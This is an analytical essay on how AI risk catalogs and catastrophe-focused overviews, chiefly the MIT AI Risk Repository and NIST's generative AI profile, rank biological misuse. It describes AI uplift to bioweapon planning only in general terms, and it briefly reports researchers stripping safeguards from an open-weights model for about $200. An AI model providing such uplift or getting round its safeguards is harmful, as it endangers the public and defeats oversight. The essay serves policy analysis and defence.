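# How AI harm catalogs and catastrophe-focused overviews rank biological misuse

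## Two kinds of AI risk document and the ways they rank a risk

Since about 2020, researchers, governments and companies have published dozens of documents that sort the possible harms of artificial intelligence into categories. Long lists that run from biased hiring to mass death tend to give biological weapons a line or two, while writers who set out to describe catastrophe often start with them. Whether this means the first group worries less about biological weapons depends on what a risk's place in a document measures, and it could measure at least six things.

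The MIT AI Risk Repository is an all-harms catalog, which is a document or database that tries to list every kind of harm from AI, from biased decisions to weapons. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024, *The AI Risk Repository*) drew its 1,725 entries from 74 earlier classifications and sorted most of them into seven domains, which are divided into 24 subdomains.

A catastrophe-focused overview covers only very large harms, such as mass death or permanent loss of human control. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), written at the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, is one example. Bioterrorism is the first hazard it covers at length.

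### Biological misuse and CBRN

Biological misuse is the deliberate use of AI to help make or use a biological weapon. This excludes laboratory accidents involving AI tools and cases where an AI system pursues a weapon without any human wanting one. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes the same boundary in its account of the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment of general-purpose AI. In that account, misuse requires a person who intends harm or crime.

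AI might help someone misuse biology by writing laboratory instructions, troubleshooting a failed experiment or answering technical questions, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law-firm summary of the same assessment. The summary adds that it is unclear how much such help raises the real-world risk, because producing a weapon also involves practical barriers. The outcome that gets the most attention is an engineered pandemic, meaning one caused by a pathogen that people have altered or built. Biological misuse is a broader term that also covers attacks with agents that do not spread from person to person.

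Many documents include biology under CBRN, short for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, rather than giving it its own category. The grouping is older than modern AI. Armies and emergency services use it because the four hazards call for overlapping equipment and training (detectors, protective suits, decontamination), and arms-control diplomats had long treated these weapons as a separate class from guns and bombs. The grouping is also convenient for writers on AI, because one sentence about a model giving dangerous technical advice can cover all four.

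A rank for CBRN risks as a group doesn't show where biological risk would rank alone. A nerve agent poisons the people it reaches, whereas a contagious pathogen can keep spreading after the attacker has stopped, so the worst cases can differ by orders of magnitude. The grouping also varies between documents, so comparing where they place "biology" means comparing different sets of risks. In the Repository, Slattery and colleagues put CBRN weapons and high-yield explosives in one subdomain with malware and autonomous weapons. The International AI Safety Report groups biological risks only with chemical ones. Hendrycks and colleagues give bioterrorism its own section, though chemical weapons also appear there.

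### Risk, severity and expected harm

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several senses of "risk". Among other things, the word can mean the cause of a possible harm (smoking is a health risk) or the probability of the harm (a smoker's risk of an early death is about 50%). It can also mean a statistical expectation value, which is the probability multiplied by a measure of severity, often the number of deaths.

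Risk managers normally want to know both how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. The European Union's AI Act uses nearly the same definition, given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. Neither definition specifies how to combine the two. Multiplication is the usual choice, but a government that especially dreads very large disasters could give severity extra weight and still satisfy both definitions.

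Three terms therefore need to stay apart. Severity is how bad a harm would be if it happened. Likelihood is the probability that it happens. Expected harm is the product:

expected harm = probability × severity

A hypothetical hazard with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 10 million people has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year. It ranks above a hazard that is certain to kill 200 people every year, both by severity and by expected deaths. If the 1 in 10,000 estimate was too high by a factor of ten, the first hazard's expected toll falls to 100 deaths a year and the order by expected deaths reverses, although the severity of both hazards is unchanged. Errors of that size are easy to make for rare catastrophes, so two people can agree completely about how terrible an engineered pandemic would be and still rank it differently by expected harm.

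Expected harm still matters most when dividing up money and effort. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites the international standard ISO 31000 for the advice to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood and to spend on mitigation in proportion to expected harm.

A list of AI risks can be useful without estimates of their likelihood or severity. Slattery and colleagues use a looser definition from the Society for Risk Analysis, under which an AI risk is the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence connected with developing or deploying AI. A risk only has to be possible to be listed, and they acknowledge that they could not capture how likely or severe each one is. As NIST notes about AI systems in general, failure to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low.

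### Six things that "rank" can mean

The most visible measure is a risk's position in the list. Writers sometimes put the most important risk first, as readers tend to assume, but the order can also follow the alphabet, the history of a field or whatever makes a sentence easier to write. In the Repository paper, the subdomain that contains biological weapons is numbered 4.2. On the project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, it is 4.3, because fraud and scams now come before it. Nothing else on the page suggests that anyone thinks fraud has become worse. Two summaries of the International AI Safety Report also differ in their order. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, from the sustainable-development institute IISD, lists biological and chemical risks last among the forms of malicious use, while the ASIS International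 account lists them second of three, ahead of cyberattacks.

A second measure is the risk's level in the hierarchy, which can be a chapter, a section within a chapter, or only an example mentioned inside a section. The Repository mentions biological weapons in the description of a subdomain but doesn't give them their own. The 2023 overview places bioterrorism one level higher, as a section under malicious use. Its top level divides risks by four kinds of cause: intentional, environmental or structural, accidental, and internal to the AI. Because bioterrorism is one instance of intentional harm, a scheme that sorts by cause will put it below the top level however dangerous it is.

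The next two measures are counts that are easy to confuse. One is the share of a database's entries that concern the risk, which rises when writers split a topic finely. The other is the share of source documents that mention the risk at all, which is available only where the compilers have reviewed earlier work. Splitting does not affect this second measure, because a document counts once whether it gives the risk a chapter or a single line. In the Repository, the weapons subdomain holds 5% of the entries, although 60% of the source documents touch on it. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under weapons or under "dangerous capabilities", but the Repository's coders had to assign each entry to the single most relevant place. Some entries on biological misuse may therefore sit outside the weapons subdomain.

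Some documents recommend actions as well as naming harms, which allows a fifth measure, a risk's share of the recommended actions. The page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes a 2024 profile for generative AI that does both. This share depends heavily on how many remedies are known, so a moderate harm with twenty known remedies will get more recommendations than a terrible one with two. The share also goes out of date, since NIST expects to add risks and suggested actions in later revisions, according to the text of the profile reprinted in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*. Some actions are also hard to assign to a single risk. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest three remedies for malicious use: better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models, and legal liability for developers. Only the first is specific to biology,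 but the other two would also affect a would-be bioterrorist.

The last way to rank a risk is to give it an explicit score for severity. Saeri and colleagues did this in a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. Their scale runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), with thresholds for each level. For example, a catastrophic harm is one that causes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

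The experts spread probability across the five levels for a five-year period, and the published mean is an average over that spread, so the study's "severity" already includes likelihood. An average can also hide the extremes. Suppose one risk is certain to land on level 3, which for physical harm covers 1 to 99 casualties, and another has an even chance of landing on level 1 or level 5. Both have a mean of 3 (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3), but the second has an expected toll of more than 500,000 deaths. The results viewer, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Delphi findings*, therefore lets readers sort the risks by either mean severity or the share of ratings in the catastrophic level.

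The experts' concerns also differed from their severity ratings. When the researchers asked them to name the three risks that concerned them most, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth of 24, but it ranked twentieth by mean severity.

### A small invented list

The six measures can rank the same risk differently even in a very short document. For example, a hypothetical review of ten earlier papers covers four risks, with 20 entries and ten recommended actions. Its headings are in alphabetical order: Deliberate misuse (which contains biological misuse and fraud), Privacy leaks, and Unfair hiring. A panel scores how bad each harm would be if it happened, from 1 to 5.

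| Risk | Position | Level | Entries (of 20) | Source papers (of 10) | Actions (of 10) | Severity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 1 | Second | 2 | 9 | 1 | 4.6 |
| Fraud | 2 | Second | 5 | 6 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Privacy leaks | 3 | Top | 6 | 7 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Unfair hiring | 4 | Top | 7 | 8 | 4 | 2.9 |

In the review, biological misuse comes first in position, number of source papers and severity score. It comes last in number of entries and actions, and is placed one level below two of the other three risks. A journalist could accurately report either that the review puts biology first or that it gives biology a tenth of its entries.

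Small editorial choices can change the rank of biological misuse further, even though the panel's score stays at 4.6. If the writers split biological misuse into eight entries, one for each stage at which AI might help, it goes from 2 of 20 entries to 8 of 26 and overtakes unfair hiring to rank first by number of entries. If they rename "Deliberate misuse" as "Wrongdoing", biological misuse drops from first to third in alphabetical order.

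### Scope and weighting

All six measures concern weighting, the prominence a document gives to each harm it covers. Scope, the rule that decides which harms the document covers at all, comes before weighting. Suppose the invented review kept only harms that could kill a million people. Fraud, privacy leaks and unfair hiring would drop out, and biological misuse would have every entry and every action, even though nobody's view of biological misuse had changed.

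The 2023 overview has a scope rule of this kind. It covers only catastrophes, so its omission of biased hiring tools is no evidence of what Hendrycks and colleagues think about discrimination. It considers bioterrorism only alongside other disasters, and the writers say that some of the catastrophes they outline are more likely than others but don't promise to list them in order of likelihood. Bioterrorism can rank first among catastrophes and still be a small share of all harms, so one person could consistently write both documents.

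Scope also determines which sources a catalog includes. Slattery and colleagues wanted broad classifications, so they excluded papers on a single category of risk. This ruled out any study devoted entirely to AI and biological weapons, however alarming its findings, but not the 2023 overview, which is one of their 74 sources. The catalog therefore includes the catastrophe literature's general surveys but not its specialist work on biology, and comparing the two kinds of document partly means comparing a collection with one of its own sources.

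Once scope is set aside, which of the six measures, if any, reveals what a document's authors think about severity?

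## The case for listing every harm: the MIT AI Risk Repository

Biological weapons take up a small part of the MIT AI Risk Repository, and its published method shows that severity had very little to do with this.

### Why make a full list

Slattery and colleagues started from a complaint about existing lists, in which researchers, companies and policymakers used one word for different problems and several words for the same problem. "Privacy" could mean that a model doesn't leak personal details from its training data, or that citizens are free from government surveillance. Two regulators could therefore agree to protect privacy and then write rules about unrelated things. Slattery and colleagues also found that only eight of the 65 documents in the April 2025 version of the catalog explicitly defined "risk."

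Earlier lists also covered only part of the field. When the team sorted them all into the same 24 subdomains, the average list covered eight and the widest covered 20. Someone who reads a single list can't tell what it leaves out. The 2023 overview of catastrophic risks, for example, touches on six subdomains and omits discrimination, privacy and misinformation.

That gap is unsurprising in a document about catastrophe, but other documents have the opposite gap. In the April 2025 version, 43% of the source documents had no entry on cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. People who worry mainly about engineered pandemics therefore also have reason to want a full list, because it shows how many general accounts of AI risk omit the whole area.

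The repository's makers also suggest that developers use the 24 subdomains as a checklist before releasing a system, and that auditors build their protocols around the seven domains. They cite the safety plans of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as examples that may address relatively few risks. In ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*, co-author Neil Thompson said the team wanted to find shortcomings in how organizations respond, for instance if everyone focused on one type of risk and overlooked others of similar importance.

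### How the team built it

The team began in April 2024 by searching Scopus, a database of academic literature, and seven preprint servers for papers on AI whose titles or abstracts combined a word like "taxonomy" with a word like "risk". These searches, together with citations and expert suggestions, produced 17,288 records.

Two reviewers therefore used ASReview, a program that learns from their decisions which papers are most likely to be relevant and shows those first. They screened 7,945 records and left the other 9,343 unread. Their conditions for stopping included seeing 50 irrelevant papers in a row and finding four papers they already knew to be relevant. One of the four had not appeared, so they switched to a different ranking model, which placed the missing paper among its first two results. They then read 91 documents in full and kept 43.

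Fewer than half of those 43 came from the database search. The team found 13 through citations, and experts suggested another nine, including the 2023 overview of catastrophic risks and *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, a 2023 paper led by Google DeepMind. The search may have missed the first of these, which has "Overview" in its title, because the final search string used only "framework", "taxonomy" and "review". The team had considered "overview" as a search term. The first version therefore included catastrophe literature partly because of which experts the team asked.

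Team members then copied each category and subcategory of risk from each document as a separate entry, keeping close to the original wording and noting the page. An entry is therefore a heading in somebody's classification, and the same danger can have many entries. For example, the set includes related taxonomies that DeepMind researchers published in 2021, 2022 and 2023, although Slattery and colleagues describe matching risks in them as near-identical.

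The team sorted the entries using best-fit framework synthesis. In this method, reviewers choose the existing classification that seems to fit best, sort a batch of material into it, change the categories to accommodate what doesn't fit, and repeat until the categories cover everything relevant. This is faster than creating categories from scratch, but the team acknowledges that the starting classification shapes how they see all the other sources.

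They did this twice, because some of the earlier lists sorted risks by cause and others by the kind of harm:

- The Causal Taxonomy grew out of a 2016 paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It records whether a source blames a human or an AI system, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment.
- The Domain Taxonomy, which contains the 24 subdomains, grew out of DeepMind's 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models. One team member sorted 100 entries, revised the categories, sorted another 100, revised them again, and then sorted the remaining 577.

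For the final coding, one person assigned each entry to the single most relevant subdomain, consulting the team where necessary. Coders followed the source's wording and tried not to guess what its authors meant. They could place 87% of the 1,725 entries in the current version. The rest gave too little detail or didn't describe a risk. The team has not yet tested whether outsiders would classify the entries the same way.

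### From 777 entries to 1,725

The first version, released in August 2024, had 777 entries from 43 documents. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), the team added 13 documents and about 300 entries in December 2024, then nine documents and about 600 entries in April 2025, bringing the total to 1,612 entries from 65 documents. The team added nine more documents in December 2025, and Slattery and colleagues reported 1,725 entries from 74 documents in the journal *Patterns* in March 2026.

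The repository grew unevenly. The first 43 documents supplied about 18 entries each, but the nine added in April 2025 supplied nearly 70 each. Those nine made up about one in seven of the documents in that version and more than a third of its entries.

The mix of sources also changes with each update, because authors, experts and the public recommend new documents. In the last round the team considered 78 and accepted nine. Two of the nine classify real incidents, one using 499 reported failures of generative AI and the other using 135 incidents involving chatbots. Such lists favor common harms and can't include a catastrophe that has never happened. Other additions give biology more weight. A 2025 paper by Chin traces how six catastrophic risks could develop, including CBRN threats, and a 2024 paper by Tang and colleagues sorts the risks of AI "scientists" by field, including biology. A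 different set of recommendations would have given biological weapons a different share of the catalog, even if nobody's opinion of the danger had changed.

### Where biological weapons sit

Most of the material on biological misuse should fall under subdomain 4.2, "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", which covers CBRN weapons along with malware and autonomous weapons.

Biological weapons share 4.2 with malware because the repository started from DeepMind's 2022 taxonomy, which was written for language models and had no heading for weapons. Its four headings for malicious use were disinformation, code for cyberattacks, fraud, and surveillance. After sorting the first 100 entries, the team widened the cyberattack heading, the nearest one available, to include weapon development and mass harm. Lethal autonomous weapons had their own heading in a different domain at that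 stage, but the next revision dropped it, and they now fall under 4.2 too. The team's notes on these changes cover which entries fit where, not how severe the harms are.

Biology is also a small part of the subdomain's description. The April 2025 version describes subdomain 4.2 in two paragraphs, and only two sentences mention biological weapons. Cyberattacks and autonomous weapons get much more space.

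The subdomain held only 5% of the repository's entries in April 2025, tied for seventh place with privacy and fraud. But it appeared in 57% of the documents, which ranked it third of 24 subdomains, behind unfair discrimination (63%) and privacy (59%). The subdomain's share of documents was 54% in the first version of the repository and is 60% in the current one.

Public descriptions of the catalog don't necessarily follow either count. When MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, announced the first version, it gave unfair discrimination, fraud and overreliance on AI as examples of risks. Fraud appeared in 34% of the documents at the time and overreliance in 24%, both well below the figure for the weapons subdomain.

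However, a document can count toward the 57% without discussing biology. DeepMind's 2022 taxonomy has no heading for weapons of any kind, but it is included, presumably because it has a heading on malicious code. Other documents may count only because they discuss drones.

Any entries on biological misuse that are outside 4.2 are most likely in subdomain 7.2, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", which covers systems that could cause mass harm through weapons development, deception, persuasion, hacking or other abilities. In April 2025, it held 4% of the entries and appeared in 25% of the documents. The team created it late, by splitting a subdomain that had confused how AI systems behave with what they can do.

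The two subdomains differ mainly in what the sources treat as the cause of the risk. In 4.2, 76% of entries attribute the risk to a human decision, while in 7.2, 91% attribute it to something an AI system does. One author might write that terrorists could use AI to develop a biological weapon, and another that AI systems may become capable of helping to develop one. Coders who follow the wording would tend to put the first sentence in 4.2 and the second in 7.2, although both authors may have the same scenario in mind.

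Together the two subdomains hold about 9% of the entries. The share that concerns biological weapons is unknown because the published tables don't break the subdomains down further. A narrower count is possible, since the MIT AI Risk Initiative lets anyone copy the full database, which includes supporting quotations and page numbers. Whoever does the count will have to decide whether to include entries that mention only "CBRN" or "weapons of mass destruction", and that decision could change the total considerably.

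### What a share of entries measures

Subdomains that appear in similar numbers of documents can have very different numbers of entries. These are seven of the 24, as they stood in April 2025:

| Subdomain | Share of entries | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of capability or robustness | 9% | 56% |
| Exposure to toxic content | 8% | 33% |
| Unfair discrimination | 6% | 63% |
| Compromise of privacy | 5% | 59% |
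| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 5% | 57% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 25% |
| Multi-agent risks | 3% | 5% |

Weapons and lack of robustness appear in almost the same share of documents, but robustness has nearly twice as many entries because the sources divide it more finely. Coders could place 1,409 entries in this version, and about 70 of them (5%) concern weapons. Those 70 came from about 36 documents, an average of about two entries per document. The same calculation gives between three and four entries per document for robustness and more than five for toxic content.

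Toxic content divides easily into categories because a company that moderates a chatbot needs separate rules for hate speech, pornography, profanity and incitement, and each rule becomes a category. But a writer warning about biological weapons can do it under one heading. The number of headings reflects how many distinctions are useful for the writer's purpose, so even a severe harm may need only a few.

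Multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another, are the most extreme case. Only three documents cover them, but these risks account for 3% of all entries, or about 14 per document. Every coded entry from one of the three, a 2025 report, concerns multi-agent risk. The repository includes this report even though the team, after registering its protocol, added a rule excluding documents on a single category of risk.

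If the team had included a comparable report that divided biological misuse into 40 categories, the weapons subdomain would have grown from about 70 of 1,409 entries (5%) to 110 of 1,449 (nearly 8%), about level with toxic content. Its share of documents would have risen only from 57% to 58%.

The share of documents is therefore the better guide to whether writers on AI risk neglect the area, though it isn't a poll of independent experts. The three DeepMind taxonomies count as three documents. Twenty of the 65 documents in the April 2025 version were narrative reviews or surveys of existing literature, so some of them probably list a risk because earlier lists did. Even allowing for a lot of repetition, it is hard to read 57% as a sign that broad classifications ignore weapons and cyberattacks. The figure doesn't show how many of them take biology in particular seriously.

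### Other wide catalogs

DeepMind's *Ethical and social risks of harm from language models* (Weidinger et al., 2021) is the most cited document in the Repository, with 1,106 citations by March 2025. It covers 13 of the 24 subdomains. It is now mainly of historical interest because it predates ChatGPT, but its structure survives in the Repository through the 2022 version.

That 2022 version marks each risk as "observed" or "anticipated". Among malicious uses, only disinformation counts as observed, while cyberattack code, fraud and surveillance are all anticipated. It therefore includes harms that had not yet happened, but has no heading for biological weapons. Its authors were writing about the language models of the time, which may explain the omission better than any view about how bad a biological attack would be.

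AIR 2024, a classification by Zeng and colleagues based on government and company policies, covers 11 subdomains, including weapons and cyberattacks. But it has no entries in the AI system safety domain, which includes dangerous capabilities and AI systems that pursue their own goals. A catalog can cover many kinds of harm and still miss much of what worries people who write about catastrophe. In the April 2025 version of the repository, the document by Gipiškis and colleagues covered the most subdomains, with 19.

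*Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* is at the narrow end, covering only subdomains 4.2 and 7.2, the two that mention weapons. Its aim was to discuss extreme risks, and a longer list would not have helped with that, even though the paper looks very incomplete when measured against the Repository.

### A list without a ranking

A government with a limited budget can't act on 1,725 entries, and an unranked list doesn't help it choose among them. A reader could also conclude that profanity and pandemics are similarly serious.

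Slattery and colleagues accept this. They present the Repository as a catalog that does not argue for the importance of one risk over another, and they list expert ratings among the things others could add. When four experts and potential users reviewed the Causal Taxonomy, one suggested recording severity and probability because policymakers would need them, but the team left that for future work. The 2026 article again calls for such ratings, and members of the team have since run the Delphi study. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's prototype AI Risk Navigator also connects the list to expert assessments, reported incidents and governance documents.

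Listing risks before rating them is sensible because experts can score only the risks they are given. They would not have rated discrimination if the list had come from a catastrophe-focused overview, or biological weapons if it had come from the 2022 DeepMind taxonomy.

The reply is weaker on finding gaps, which was one of the main reasons for making the list. An omission matters only if the missing harm is important, and the catalog doesn't measure importance. If a company's safety plan covers three risks, the checklist can't show whether the company overlooked the other 21 subdomains or studied them all and picked the three it considers gravest.

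The AI Risk Repository sometimes goes beyond its own data. It says that several areas seem underexplored relative to their importance, and that the welfare of AI systems, which appears in only 3% of documents, deserves more attention. That may be right, but the argument has to come from outside the Repository, because low coverage could equally mean that a problem is neglected or that it is minor.

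Later ratings also use these categories, so an expert who scores subdomain 4.2 has to give one score for malware, autonomous drones and engineered pandemics. Two experts who agree about both ransomware and pandemics could still give very different scores if one thinks first of ransomware and the other thinks first of a pandemic. Averaging their scores would not show what either thinks about biological misuse, and someone would have to split the subdomain and ask again to find out.

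## NIST's generative AI profile: first on the list, with a cautious assessment

NIST's generative AI profile, a US government guide to AI that produces text, images or other content, has separate categories for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. CBRN comes first of the twelve categories, but the list is alphabetical, so its position doesn't mean that the government considers these weapons the gravest danger from generative AI. The text under the CBRN heading is cautious.

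### What the profile is for

NIST released the guide, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1), on July 26, 2024. President Biden had required it in a 2023 executive order on AI.

The profile accompanies NIST's general AI risk framework, published in January 2023, which divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Roughly, an organization sets its policies, works out what could go wrong, tests for it and responds. A profile applies these functions to a particular setting or technology, and this one covers generative AI in any sector.

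Use of the profile is voluntary. NIST wrote it for organizations that design, develop, use or evaluate AI, so its readers could include the company that trains a large model and a hospital that buys a chatbot built on it. The company has much more influence over CBRN risk because it can choose the training data and test the model's abilities before release, while the hospital mostly has to rely on what the company did. NIST accepts that actions relevant to developers may not be relevant to organizations that only deploy a system.

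### Twelve categories in alphabetical order

NIST lists the risks in this order:

1. CBRN Information or Capabilities
2. Confabulation (confident false statements, often called hallucinations)
3. Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content
4. Data Privacy
5. Environmental Impacts
6. Harmful Bias or Homogenization
7. Human-AI Configuration (such as relying on a system too much)
8. Information Integrity (including disinformation)
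9. Information Security (including cyberattacks)
10. Intellectual Property
11. Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content
12. Value Chain and Component Integration (problems with suppliers' data and software)

NIST doesn't say that it listed the risks alphabetically, only that it named each one after its outcome, object or source. But twelve headings can be arranged in 479,001,600 ways, so their alphabetical order is very unlikely to be an accident.

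CBRN's first place therefore depends on its name. If NIST had called the category "Weapons of Mass Destruction", it would have come last, after supply chains.

In a footnote, NIST also offers a second arrangement as one way organizations could sort the risks, based partly on the interim version of the International AI Safety Report. It has three groups: technical failures, misuse by humans, and risks to society or the wider environment. CBRN is first in the misuse group but sixth overall, because five technical risks come before it. NIST doesn't say that this arrangement changes the importance of the risks.

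### What NIST wrote about CBRN risk

In the CBRN section, which is about half a page long, NIST begins by writing that generative AI may in the future make it easier for malicious people to obtain CBRN weapons, or the knowledge, materials and tools needed for them. Much of the relevant biological and chemical information is already public, but a language model could help people analyze and combine it, especially those without scientific training.

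NIST then cites recent studies available in 2024, including work by OpenAI and the research institute RAND, which found that language models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine provided. NIST takes this to suggest that the best models at the time of the studies did not substantially increase the likelihood of an attack. It adds that producing or using a chemical or biological agent would still require expertise, materials and infrastructure.

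This assessment applies to the models of 2023 and early 2024. AI has improved a lot since then, so "minimal" may no longer describe the models available in late 2026.

NIST also says the effect of AI will depend on which barriers stop would-be attackers and how much AI can help overcome them. A more knowledgeable model could matter a lot if most attackers fail because they lack information, but a model that only answers questions will matter less if they fail in the laboratory. NIST mentions information as one possible barrier but doesn't say how important it is.

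The section treats biological and chemical design tools separately. These are specialized AI systems, trained on scientific data, that help researchers design molecules or organisms. NIST thought they might add abilities that text-based models lack, and that assessing their potential for harm would be important as they improved. It recommended monitoring how well AI tools help with planning CBRN weapons, and what data and tools generative AI systems can access.

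Almost everything specific in the section is about biology and chemistry. Radiological and nuclear weapons are also in the heading, but they appear only as part of the abbreviation. The section is therefore more informative about biological risk than the heading suggests, and its biological evidence is mostly reassuring.

### A scope rule that fits CBRN awkwardly

NIST's profile covers risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and it focuses on those for which empirical evidence already exists. NIST did not consider speculative risks that might arise from more advanced future systems.

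This rule about evidence excludes much of what writers on catastrophe discuss. For example, none of the twelve categories is about people losing control of an AI system, although one of the four main parts of the 2023 overview of catastrophic risks covers such dangers. The omission follows from the rule and isn't a judgment of severity.

CBRN risk does not fit the same rule well. The section on it begins "In the future", and NIST acknowledges that existing tools lack some of the abilities it describes. The studies NIST relied on had found little effect.

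Two explanations for including the category anyway are plausible. NIST may have meant only that researchers had studied the risk, whatever they found, in which case its inclusion is weak evidence of how severe NIST thought it was. Or NIST may have relaxed the rule because an attack could be so deadly, which would make the inclusion much stronger evidence that NIST thought the risk severe. The first explanation is simpler, since NIST states one rule for the whole document and mentions no exceptions. NIST need not have thought an attack likely under either explanation.

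NIST suggests that organizations "may additionally wish" to allocate resources according to the severity and likelihood of risks. But it gives no score or probability for any of the twelve risks. It says estimates are difficult because there is little public information about training data and the science of measuring AI and its safety is immature.

The profile leaves the ranking to each organization. Its suggested actions include keeping an up-to-date hierarchy of risks and making independent evaluations proportional to the risks an organization has identified. A company training a frontier model could rank CBRN first, and a museum using AI to write captions could rank it near the bottom, and both would be following the profile. This advice would make little sense if the order of NIST's list were already a ranking.

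### Thirty-one of 212 actions

Most of the profile is tables of suggested actions. NIST tags each action with the risks it addresses, so readers can count how many concern CBRN.

| Category | Actions with this tag | Share of all 212 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Information Integrity | 73 | 34% |
| Human-AI Configuration | 58 | 27% |
| Harmful Bias | 57 | 27% |
| Information Security | 51 | 24% |
| CBRN | 31 | 15% |
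| Confabulation | 18 | 8% |
| Environmental Impacts | 4 | 2% |

These figures come from a hand count of the tables, treating each row with its own identification number as one action. An action counts toward every risk in its tag column, so the shares for all twelve categories add up to well over 100%. Two rows with the variant tag "CBRN Information and Capability" count as CBRN.

By this measure, CBRN falls from first place to the middle of the list. Information integrity leads by a wide margin, largely because of how NIST gathered its advice. NIST consulted a public working group that dealt with only four topics: governance, pre-deployment testing, incident reporting, and content provenance (tracing where content came from and whether AI made it). NIST says the suggested actions mainly address these topics.

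Provenance has many techniques, and NIST lists separate actions for several of them, such as measuring how reliable watermarks are, surveying users about whether content seems authentic, and recording changes to datasets. The working group had no equivalent topic that would have produced a long list of biosecurity measures. The gap between 73 and 31 is therefore weak evidence about how NIST compares disinformation with biological weapons.

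Many of the 31 actions are also not specific to CBRN. All of them have at least one other tag, whereas 24 actions are tagged only with information integrity. Only seven of the 31 mention CBRN in their wording. The others are mostly general precautions, such as protecting whistleblowers or thinking through possible threats. None is specifically about biology or mentions the design tools that NIST had said it would be important to assess.

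On the other hand, some of the CBRN actions are among the most demanding in the profile. NIST suggests that organizations:

- write a test plan before developing highly capable models, to check periodically for misuse of CBRN information or offensive cyber capabilities
- involve national security professionals when a system may raise national security risks
- set minimum standards that a system must meet before anyone approves its deployment
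- prepare a plan to halt development or deployment if the risk becomes unacceptable.

A simple count gives the plan to halt development the same weight as a survey of users. A company that took all 31 actions seriously might spend more on them than on the 73 for information integrity.

### The Johns Hopkins criticism of the draft

NIST published a draft of the profile in April 2024 and asked for comments. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024), which has worked on biosecurity for 25 years, replied in June that the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) category was both too broad and too narrow.

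The draft called the category "CBRN Information" and had it cover easier access to harmful information about these weapons or "other dangerous biological materials". The Center objected that this would include a lot of information that does not meaningfully increase risk, such as general facts about the bacterium that causes anthrax, which is a known weapon but also occurs in nature. "Dangerous biological materials" was also vague, since it could mean a laboratory chemical that gives one person a severe allergic reaction or a pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

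The category was too narrow because AI can do more than provide information. For instance, it might coach a beginner through practical laboratory work or operate automated equipment. The Center thought such abilities could be much more concerning than access to information.

It proposed "CBRN Capabilities" instead, limited to abilities that could enable society-wide harm to people, animals, plants or the environment. This would have added a severity threshold to the category, like the one catastrophe-focused overviews apply to an entire document.

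The Center also wanted NIST to treat chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks separately, because organizations would need different measures for each. Biological design tools were advancing quickly, while radiological and nuclear design tools were not appearing at the same pace or scale.

Within biology, the Center asked for priority to go to two abilities: making it much easier to bring back extinct or laboratory-only viruses that could start pandemics, and making it easier to create new pathogens with pandemic potential. Because organizations have limited resources, the Center advised them to start with unacceptable risks instead of assessing every possible misuse of biology.

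This is a good argument for ranking risks within biology and not expecting one set of precautions to cover four kinds of weapon. It doesn't establish that biological weapons are worse than chemical, radiological or nuclear ones. The Center specializes in biology and said it was not commenting on the threats from the other three.

The Center was also less reassured than NIST by the early studies. In OpenAI's experiment, experts who could use GPT-4 scored higher for accuracy on all five measures of planning, but the differences were not statistically significant. NIST cited this experiment among those that found minimal help, while the Center thought it suggested that future models might provide some benefit over existing resources. Both readings are reasonable, because a small study can miss a modest effect.

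The Center's other main complaint was about the draft's recommended actions. It pointed to four that dealt with CBRN information in training data and said NIST should also cover later stages, including after release. Removing dangerous material from the training data may not be enough if a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because other people can then retrain it. Researchers at MIT had already removed safeguards from one such model using about $200 of computing.

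### What NIST changed

The final profile met some of these requests, at least in part:

| What the Center wanted | What the final profile has |
|---|---|
| "CBRN Capabilities" instead of "CBRN Information" | "CBRN Information or Capabilities" |
| A focus on harm to whole societies | No such threshold |
| Four separate categories | One combined category |
| Priority for two abilities related to pandemics | No ranking within biology |
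| Actions for every stage of a model's life | Actions on training data, testing and monitoring after release |

NIST also widened the definition when it renamed the category. The definition now includes "design capabilities", so it is a better fit than the draft for AI systems that help design an agent. But NIST replaced "dangerous biological materials" with "dangerous materials or agents", which is even less specific. The Center had wanted a category that put pandemics well ahead of minor biological hazards, and the final wording still doesn't distinguish between them.

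The final actions cover much more than training data. NIST suggests evaluating a model's abilities before deployment and regularly afterward, checking whether people can get around its safeguards, and monitoring it for CBRN risks while it is in use. NIST says public comments informed the profile but doesn't say which comments led to which changes, so the Center may not have prompted any particular one.

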